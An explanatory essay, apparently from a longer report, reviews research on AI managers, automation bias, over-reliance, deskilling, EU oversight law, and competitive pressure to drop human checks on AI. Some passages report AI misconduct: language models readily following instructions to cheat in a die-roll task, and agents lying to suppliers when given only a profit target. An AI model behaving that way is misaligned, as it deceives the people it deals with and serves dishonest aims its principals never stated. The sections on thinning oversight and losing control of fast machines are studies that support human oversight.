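*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) repeated the game with 2,505 people and only AI managers. When the manager was described in text, winning or losing again had the largest effect. The manager's gender had no clear effect, which casts some doubt on the earlier finding. Losers were more forgiving if the description made the AI sound capable. When participants saw a face instead, these signs of competence mattered less, and participants rated feminine faces as more competent and trustworthy. If a company surveys its staff about a new AI manager, the answers may therefore mainly reflect who got the bonus, and rewriting the manager's profile could change them.

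### When coordination becomes compliance

None of these experiments lasted more than two days. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 American workers who had used an AI system at work for at least three months. Five of them worked in jobs where the system acted as a manager, for example by assigning shifts or recommending whom to hire.

In those five jobs, people had to explain themselves only when they departed from the system. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made its recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The system was formally at level 4, like Luna, but having to justify departures gave its recommendation more force than that level implies.

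A worker at a chain restaurant wondered why the system always assigned the same colleague to the bar. Speed may have been the reason, but the crew couldn't check. Explaining one day's rota wouldn't have helped much, because the complaint was about a pattern over weeks. The worker also missed talking to managers and colleagues, which was how people had learned the job and negotiated exceptions. Staff sometimes ignored the system until somebody came to check on them.

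A supply chain analyst had the opposite complaint, that colleagues who ignored the system disrupted everyone else's work. Both views can be right, because a schedule works only if most people follow it, and people are more likely to follow one they can question.

Bank employees in the study had another problem, which was having to tell customers whether software had approved or refused their loans. One employee saw the software accept one applicant and reject another in a very similar position, and could only apologise. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, because a person takes the blame for decisions the machine has the authority to make. The study has only five interviews about managers, so it can't show how common any of this is, but it identifies problems that a 15-minute experiment would miss.

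### Is a machine fairer than a foreman?

Human managers can have favourites. In *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace*, the economists Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul (2009) studied supervisors on a British fruit farm. While the supervisors earned a fixed wage, they favoured pickers they had social ties to, regardless of ability. After the farm tied the supervisors' pay to output, they favoured the most able pickers instead. Software would have no social ties to the pickers, but the farm got much of the same benefit by changing how it paid its supervisors.

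Workers seem to value this impartiality where they suspect favouritism. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai et al., 2022) describes a 15-day experiment in an Alibaba warehouse in China. Half the workers got their lists of items to pick from a machine and half from a person, with the lists assigned by the same rule. The machine's group considered the process much fairer and picked items about 16% to 18% faster. This is the best evidence in favour of machine bosses, since it comes from real employees doing their usual work. It also fits with the study of lost status, since people doing creative work may feel insulted by having a machine boss, while those who think the foreman gives friends the easy lists may be relieved.

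Machines can also be consistent and available. A fixed rule produces the same result for the same work every time, and GPT-3 returned personal comments on each coffee shop name within 20 seconds, at any hour. Jarrahi, Möhlmann and Lee (2023), in *Algorithmic Management*, note that software can screen large numbers of job applicants cheaply. But simple rules are more consistent than AI agents, which often struggled in the Princeton reliability tests when somebody reworded a request. A fixed rule can also repeat the same mistake, as it would for the unlucky new drivers.

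The case against machine bosses is mostly about how companies use the software, rather than the decisions it makes. The restaurant crew couldn't see the criteria, the warehouse scanner records every pause, and a courier whose account stops working may have no one to ask. A company could fix much of this without giving up the software, by publishing its rules, collecting less data and paying people to hear appeals. Those fixes cost money, which may be why companies often leave them out.

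### The accurate worker or the happy one?

Effectiveness and people's enjoyment of their work can conflict even when the work is well designed. In 1973 Herbert Simon asked whether organisations should make "a deliberate sacrifice of effectiveness and efficiency" so that people could enjoy their work. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, quote his question and measure how people and AI models answer it.

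They asked 200 Americans to play a manager who gives each of a series of projects to an AI or a human worker. For each project, participants saw how much more accurate one worker would be than the other, and how much more or less the person would enjoy it than their usual task, from −100 to 100. The researchers then fitted this formula to the choices:

P(person gets the project) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bΔ + cρ))

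Δ is the person's lead in accuracy, which is negative if the AI is better, and ρ is the person's enjoyment. The ratio b/c is the number of enjoyment points needed to offset one point of accuracy. For these participants it was 3.46, so if the AI was 10 points more accurate, the project had to be about 35 points more enjoyable to compensate. The ratio was lower for sparing somebody an unpleasant task (3.01) than for giving them a pleasant one (4.05), which means people cared more about sparing somebody an unpleasant task.

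Another 600 people saw each project labelled as low, medium or high stakes. Their exchange rate was 2.96 for low stakes, 4.03 for medium and 6.11 for high. Enjoyment still counted when the stakes were high, but about half as much as when they were low.

The researchers gave the same choices to 21 language models. Like people, most gave some weight to enjoyment, but their choices depended far more on the stakes. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 gave enjoyment more weight than people did. At high stakes, 19 gave it less, and 11 had exchange rates above 20, meaning they practically always chose the more accurate worker. Five of those 11, including GPT-6.1 Sol, did so every time. Between low and high stakes, the exchange rate rose by about 3 points for people and by 18 for the median model.

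Some companies call every project critical. If such a company had a language model assign work, the word "high" in the instructions could be enough to make the model ignore the staff's interests. Switching models could also change the policy without anyone deciding to. The company could avoid both problems by choosing its own exchange rate between project needs and staff interests and writing it into the software.

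The participants weren't real managers, though, and had no money at stake. They also saw the worker's enjoyment as a number, which a real manager has to guess. Each project involved a different worker, so nobody could become unhappy over time and quit. In a real firm, workers may eventually resign if their manager ignores their enjoyment, which would bring the company's interest closer to theirs.

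The best manager for a company's owner won't always be the best for its workers. In Minecraft, the rule-based AI got the most output for each cent of wages because it kept people motivated for 40% less, so it was the best manager for the factory's owner but worse than a human for the players. Calling it "better" without saying for whom hides a transfer of money from workers to owners. A fairer comparison would give both managers the same total to spend on wages, so that neither could win by underpaying people, and would count resignations and injuries over at least a year.

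### What the law allows

European law limits what a machine boss may decide. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a job would normally qualify. The law makes exceptions if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, another law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

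The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a company can have an employee click "approve" on a machine's decision. Courts have begun to examine whether such human review is real. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for several drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud, and found that human involvement in the decisions had been little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a recommendation that managers almost always follow might count as an automated decision too.

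The Platform Work Directive of 2024 is stricter, but it covers only work through digital platforms. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists its main rights as information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and the ability to contest them. A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, so dismissals cannot be automated above level 5. The platform must answer a request for review within two weeks. It may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations. These rules protect self-employed couriers as well as employees. The directive also presumes that a worker is an employee if the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

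No government voted against the directive and only Germany abstained, according to the blog post *Zero for 27* (Thoughts of European, 2026). Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, but only four of the 27 did so in time (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The four were Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, according to the Hungarian news article *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). The day before the deadline, about half of the countries without a law were debating one. The European Commission has urged the late countries to hurry and can seek fines.

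The directive is addressed to governments, so until a country passes its own law, a courier there generally can't use it against a private platform and has to rely on the GDPR. Stawiska adds that unions fear some countries will use the occasion to weaken their existing labour laws.

In Germany, the Bundesrat, which represents the states, called on the government to present a bill before the deadline. It also suggested making food delivery platforms employ their riders directly, which Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support in *Employees without Employers*. Many riders in Germany work for subcontractors rather than for the company whose app directs them. A right to human review does little for a rider if the person who hears the appeal can't see why the app made its decision or can't reverse it.

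## Why do individuals hand decisions to machines?

European law relies on human reviewers to catch a machine's bad decisions. That protects a courier only if the reviewer notices the mistake and is willing to overrule it. Experiments going back more than thirty years have found that people follow bad advice from machines when they could have caught the error, and that they also reject generally good advice after seeing the machine make a mistake.

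### Watching a machine that is nearly always right

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured it with 80 students who flew a simple simulated aircraft. They had to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and press the right button for each of 100 events. Half the students also had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. It missed six events and gave the wrong instruction for six others. These students knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always accurate.

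On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it didn't mention, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet these students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were.

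Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled correctly and lost about six on the other 12. At those rates, the aid would stop helping once it got about a fifth of events wrong. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a similar estimate, that aids can start to do more harm than good when their reliability falls below 70–75%.

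Complacency is the related habit of not checking a machine's work. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while software watched for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the software caught stayed constant for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant software were much worse than the others at noticing what it missed. But when watching for malfunctions was their only task, people did it very well. So the main reason people stop checking is probably that they have other work to do, as managers do, rather than that they get bored.

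Checking also brings few rewards. Suppose an office manager approves 50 machine decisions a day, one in 1,000 is wrong, and a proper check takes two minutes. On average, the manager will find one mistake every 20 working days, after about 33 hours of checking. A manager who approves everything unread for a week has a 78% chance of letting no mistake through, and may not hear about any that do get through.

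Expertise only partly protects people from relying too much on machines. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research, finds automation bias in beginners, experts and teams, and concludes that training and instructions can't prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

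Changing what people see may reduce their overreliance on AI more than warning them does. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on hiring software in which showing users several separate ratings of each candidate, instead of one overall score, helped. Reminding users that they were responsible for the final decision didn't. The same article reports a study in which AI raised 40 clinicians' accuracy on knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%. Automation bias caused almost half of the remaining mistakes, or roughly 17 per 1,000 scans, but the AI had prevented more than 90 mistakes per 1,000.

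### Dropping a model after it errs

Other experiments found that people trusted machines too little. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict outcomes such as how well business students had done, using details from their applications. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

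Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises their finding that people were more likely to follow the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

The two results can be reconciled because Logg's participants generally hadn't seen the algorithm fail, whereas Dietvorst's had. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that an error reduces trust in a machine more than in a colleague because people expect automation to be perfect. If so, people would trust a machine too much at first and too little after seeing it make a mistake.

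Aversion to algorithms also depends on the task. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites evidence that it is stronger for subjective tasks that seem to need human insight, which would include much of staff management. *Who's Sense is This?* (2026) proposes that the stakes matter too, because Dietvorst's task resembled university admissions while one of Logg's was predicting hit songs. This comparison is weak evidence, since nobody in Dietvorst's experiments was admitting actual students, and the studies also differed in whether people saw the algorithm make errors.

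Experts tend to rely on algorithms less than other people do, which can make them less accurate. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors gained very little from a model that outscored them, though this is a single trial and the model is now very old.

People become more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its output, even slightly, according to a 2018 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues cited in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026). But in a study of four companies by Fildes and colleagues, planners often made demand forecasts worse by changing them slightly. A firm might still allow such changes if its planners would otherwise ignore the software, and it could limit the damage by capping how far they can move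 a forecast.

### Advice from a chatbot

Language models argue for their answers, which a gauge or a statistical model can't do. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. The fifth conversation showed how much people still relied on it.

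When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time in the fifth conversation, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive. Trust in the assistant started high and fell only when people saw evidence of its mistakes, which fits the explanation of Dietvorst's and Logg's results. In a separate experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

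The questions were hard puzzles with two possible answers, so people had little knowledge of their own to check the assistant's advice against. They could probably judge advice about their own work better. But managers often lack feedback too. A manager who follows an AI's advice on whom to hire may wait a year to learn how well that person does the job, and will never learn how the rejected candidates would have done.

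Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". According to Evidence Investor, they gave 1,372 people puzzles that tempt the reader into a quick wrong answer. People could consult a GPT-4o assistant that was secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that people accepted 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. They were also 11.7% more confident than people who worked without AI.

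AI advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The study deliberately used questions that its AI nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In the experiment that also measured confidence, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

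| | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

When money was at stake, people consulted the AI a little less and answered more accurately, but they declined to answer about as often. In later experiments, reminding people of the money before every question raised the rate of declining to 7% or 8% among those with AI, still far below the 39% to 41% among those without it. AI's effect was just as strong when its advice appeared unrequested, as it does in many search engines and office programs.

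Because Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions that the AI would get wrong, their results don't show that AI makes people less accurate in general. Some newer models got most of the questions right. The confidence is more worrying, because a manager who feels sure doesn't delay a decision or ask someone who knows.

### Getting a machine to cheat

Some people delegate because it lets them profit from something they wouldn't do themselves. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a task in which people report a die roll and earn more for higher numbers. About 95% of people were honest when they reported their own rolls. Others had a machine report for them, either by giving it explicit rules, choosing examples for it to learn from, or only setting a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Of those who set a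 goal, only 12% to 16% were honest.

Setting a goal for a machine lets people ask for a lie without saying so. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) describes a version of the experiment with written instructions, in which one participant told the machine to do what it thought was right but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Cheating also rose when people had no choice about delegating, so dishonest people choosing to use the machine can't fully explain the results.

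A human assistant might refuse such a request. Köbis and colleagues found that language models were far more likely than people to follow instructions to cheat fully. Explicit prohibitions written for the specific task reduced the cheating but usually didn't end it. Those models are now old, but newer agents in the vending machine simulation lied to suppliers when their instructions mentioned only the bank balance. A business owner who gives an agent only a profit target can therefore benefit from misconduct without ordering or even knowing about it.

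### Do people lose the skill?

A person who hands over a task for long enough may get worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

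In the three months before they started using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it.

But the study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from the waiting list. These patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways the records don't show. The later group was slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but included more men, which makes them more likely. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found the fall.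 Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't record how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects what they find.

Another reason for doubt is that on days when the doctors had the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% from before it arrived. In a review of 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. The Polish doctors may have become worse even with the AI's help, but it seems at least as likely that the patients or working conditions had changed.

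A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested the same worry differently. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
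| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss in either group. They suggest that the Polish effect may be real but temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days. It may also matter that the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they had little reason to rely on it.

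Loss of skill is therefore plausible but unproven in this case. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to months with and without AI, then swap them. Loss of skill matters for managers because they may have to take over when a machine fails, and because people who have lost a skill are worse at judging when to overrule the machine.

### When is it reasonable to defer?

*Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) quotes Shaw and Nave as saying that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because a system may be statistically better than the person using it. For example, over 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, a machine that is right 95% of the time would make 50 mistakes, while a person who is right 85% of the time would make 150.

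Suppose a person would get 850 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right and a machine would get 950 right. If the person overrules the machine every time they disagree, the person is in effect making all the decisions, and 850 come out right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree about 185 times, and the machine is right in about 143 of those cases. So when the person feels sure that the machine is wrong, the machine is still right about three times out of four, unless the person can tell which disagreements are the machine's mistakes.

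The machine gets 950 decisions right and 50 wrong, so a person who can overrule it does better than the machine only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. To do that, they have to be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a right one. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people whom a program advised to steer left or right rejected 43.4% of its wrong advice and 24.7% of its right advice, a ratio of less than two. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the ratio was about three.

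| What the person does | Mistakes corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Overrules at every disagreement | 43 | 143 | 850 |
| Overrules 60% of wrong and 2% of right decisions | 30 | 19 | 961 |
| Overrules 60% of wrong and 4% of right decisions | 30 | 38 | 942 |
| Overrules as often as people did in the steering study | 22 | 235 | 737 |

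The last row is only an illustration, because people would probably overrule a 95% accurate machine less often than they overruled that program. But in the middle rows, a reviewer who catches most of the machine's mistakes still does harm by wrongly overruling only one good decision in 25.

A reviewer has a better chance of improving on the machine's decision when they have information it lacks, like the joinery planner who phones a customer about a deadline or the forecasters whose large adjustments helped. But *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites research showing that decision-makers with private information weigh AI advice naively. They tend to average their own view with the machine's in much the same way each time, when they should depart from the machine's view mainly when their information matters. A useful rule would be to overrule the machine only if one can name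 a relevant fact it didn't have.

The machine can also help pick out the doubtful cases. Suppose it flags its 100 least certain decisions, and these contain 30 of its 50 mistakes. It is right on only 70 of them, so a person who gets 85 right would raise the total correct to 965 while reviewing a tenth as many cases. This depends on the machine estimating its own uncertainty well, which newer models do better, according to the Princeton reliability tests. The person must also get more than 70% of the flagged cases right, and a person's 85% average may not hold for these harder cases.

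So far, every mistake has counted the same. Suppose instead that the machine approves invoices, paying a fraudulent one costs $1,000, and holding a genuine one for a day costs $10. A reviewer as poor as the people in the steering study would stop about 22 of 50 fraudulent invoices and delay about 235 of 950 genuine ones. That would save nearly $22,000 at a cost of about $2,350. A reviewer much worse than the machine at judging invoices can therefore still be worth having, if they can only hold payments and can't approve ones the machine has rejected.

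## Why do organisations hand over control despite doubts?

Managers often give an AI system more authority while doubting that it is ready, and they may have sound business reasons. For example, a company may stop having a person check invoices, even when the check is worth the reviewer's wages, because it delays payments or because a rival has dropped its own. The organisation usually gets the savings, while customers, staff or the public bear part of the risk.

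### Too fast to supervise

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people could lose control of a machine no cleverer than they are. Machines act much faster than people within a limited range of tasks, so people may work out what a machine is doing only after it has finished, when criticism no longer helps. To prevent a disaster, their understanding has to keep pace with the machine.

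A stop button doesn't solve this, because somebody has to know when to press it. Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output. Its owner may be bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

The American trading firm Knight Capital had this problem on 1 August 2012, when faulty software began sending millions of unintended orders to the stock market. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop the orders, and one of their attempted fixes made things worse. The firm lost more than $460 million.

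A second machine can sometimes intervene when people are too slow. American stock exchanges automatically halt trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day, which gives people time to think. But an automatic stop only covers dangers its designers foresaw. The bottle factory would have needed a limit on unsold stock, but its owner had asked only for output.

Human checks also remove much of the speed that an organisation paid for. If a lender's software can decide on a loan in a minute but a person takes several days to approve the decision, the customer may go elsewhere. The lender then has a reason to stop requiring human approval, even if it sometimes prevents a bad loan.

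### Cost, vacancies and targets

Organisations can easily see what human checks cost, but the mistakes those checks prevent rarely appear in a budget. From 2015, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme automated the search for overpaid welfare benefits and removed most of the manual checking. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the software spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across the year.

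If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits in the second half, the software would spread the income evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and flag the person for hiding earnings while on benefits. An employee with the payslips could have seen the error. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, and in 2020 the government agreed to refund A$721 million to people it had wrongly pursued.

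An organisation that is short of staff may compare software with having no one available, rather than with a skilled worker. If a hospital has no radiologist at night, it can have software read a scan now or wait for a doctor in the morning. The software may be worse than a radiologist but better than waiting. The shortage of air traffic controllers creates similar pressure. Once software covers a vacancy, the employer has less reason to fill it, and the stopgap can become permanent without anyone comparing it with a fully staffed service.

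Pressure can also come from senior management. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their output with AI within a year, measured by accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers there, found that output per developer had roughly doubled by the tenth month. The paper also mentions the online retail company Shopify, which called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

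The announcement itself barely changed output. Developers produced about 12% more when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. So the target probably worked mainly by getting people to start. The target also shaped what the company noticed, because the count of accepted changes recorded the extra output but not how carefully anyone had checked it.

### A game between two firms

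Competition can push a firm to drop checks that its managers want to keep. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that companies with strict human oversight will fall behind those that give AI more control, perhaps until they can no longer compete.

A simple game shows how this could happen. Two lenders use AI to approve loans, and each decides whether to keep its human checks. The numbers are yearly profits in millions of dollars.

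| | B keeps checks | B drops checks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps checks** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| **A drops checks** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If lender B keeps its checks, lender A earns 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If B drops its checks, A earns 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping them. A therefore earns 1 more by dropping its checks whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop their checks, even if they think the checks are useful. Each then earns 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept them.

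Now suppose a lender without checks has to pay 2 in compensation for bad decisions. If its rival keeps checks, the lender earns 4 − 2 = 2 by dropping its own, instead of 3 by keeping them. If its rival drops checks, the lender earns 2 − 2 = 0 by doing the same, instead of 1. Each lender now does better by keeping its checks, whatever the other does.

A lender gains only 1 by dropping its checks, so an expected liability cost above 1 would change its decision. If the lender has a one-in-ten chance of having to pay, the payment must be more than 10.

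The game leaves out customers who would pay for safety. If human checks brought a lender more than 1 in extra business, it would keep them even without the threat of liability. The game also leaves out later years. A lender that drops its checks gains 1 this year but loses 1 in each later year once its rival copies it, so two patient lenders might both keep their checks. But both incentives require people outside the firm to see whether its checks are real, and a careful approval looks much the same to them as a hurried one.

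The payoffs are also based on the assumption that the checks are worth having. If the AI judges loans better than the reviewers do, dropping the checks could leave the lenders and their customers better off. A real lender could also keep a reviewer but give that person too little time, which saves most of the cost and may still protect the lender in court.

### Twenty hours of checking a day

Suppose an AI decides 600 refund requests a day and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking them all takes 20 hours. If a reviewer can do six hours of careful checking a day, the company needs four reviewers. If it has only one, that person can check 180 decisions properly and approve the other 420 unread, or spend 36 seconds on each of the 600. Either way, the company can truthfully say that a person approved every decision.

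If an AI's workload grows faster than the team reviewing its work, an organisation can hand over control without deciding to abolish oversight. At the company He and colleagues studied, code changes rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers rose to 1.5 times theirs, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
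| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment.

The results did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. This is good evidence that less human checking need not lead to worse results. Perhaps many of the old reviews caught little, or the AI reviewers caught as much as people had.

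He and colleagues read their findings as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage. Their measures miss service failures, many defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, which made it an unusually favourable place for AI. A company can often undo a bad code change, but a wrongly dismissed worker or a rejected loan applicant may not wait for a correction.

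Human review of code is thinning well beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People typically reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the share was usually about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. Because reviewers also commented less on code with no sign of AI use, they were probably short of time rather than especially trusting of AI.

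### What the law asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants or allocates work on the basis of people's behaviour. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the rule, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system safely. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose competent, trained overseers and give them enough authority.

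None of this applies yet. The duty was due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late. A private employer that starts using a hiring system before the deadline is exempt unless the system's design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make such systems comply. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until late 2027, only contracts can settle whether a human fallback is real.

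Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts it with the GDPR's rule against decisions based solely on automated processing, which seems to require a person to take part in every decision. Someone who monitors the whole system and can intervene may protect people better than someone who approves each case without looking. In the refund example, a reviewer who studied 180 decisions and could suspend the AI might do more good than one who glanced at all 600. But the 420 customers whose cases nobody read would still need a way to complain.

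Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, doubts that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can do oversight work that, on the evidence, they mostly can't. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and their suppliers shift responsibility onto front-line staff. Overseers also have many cases and little time, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Spatola observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) that American policymakers still treat a human in the loop as the default safeguard for AI in government.

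Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit both to public review. This would expose the refund problem, since the agency would have to explain how one person does 20 hours of checking a day. It would also delay useful systems, and the evidence could go out of date whenever the supplier changes the model. The proposal still seems better than requiring a human signature, because it requires evidence that the oversight works before anyone relies on it.

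### Who takes the blame?

Handing a decision to software can also protect the manager who would otherwise have made it. Lee and colleagues found that people who follow the software rarely have to explain themselves. Some companies have gone further and blamed the software. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about a discount for bereaved travellers, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and made the airline pay about C$800.

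In accidents, blame often falls on the person nearest the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person protects the technology's reputation instead of the driver. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water, when it had too little. Early news reports blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a filter that helped set off the accident.

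Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety practices. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own software was driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

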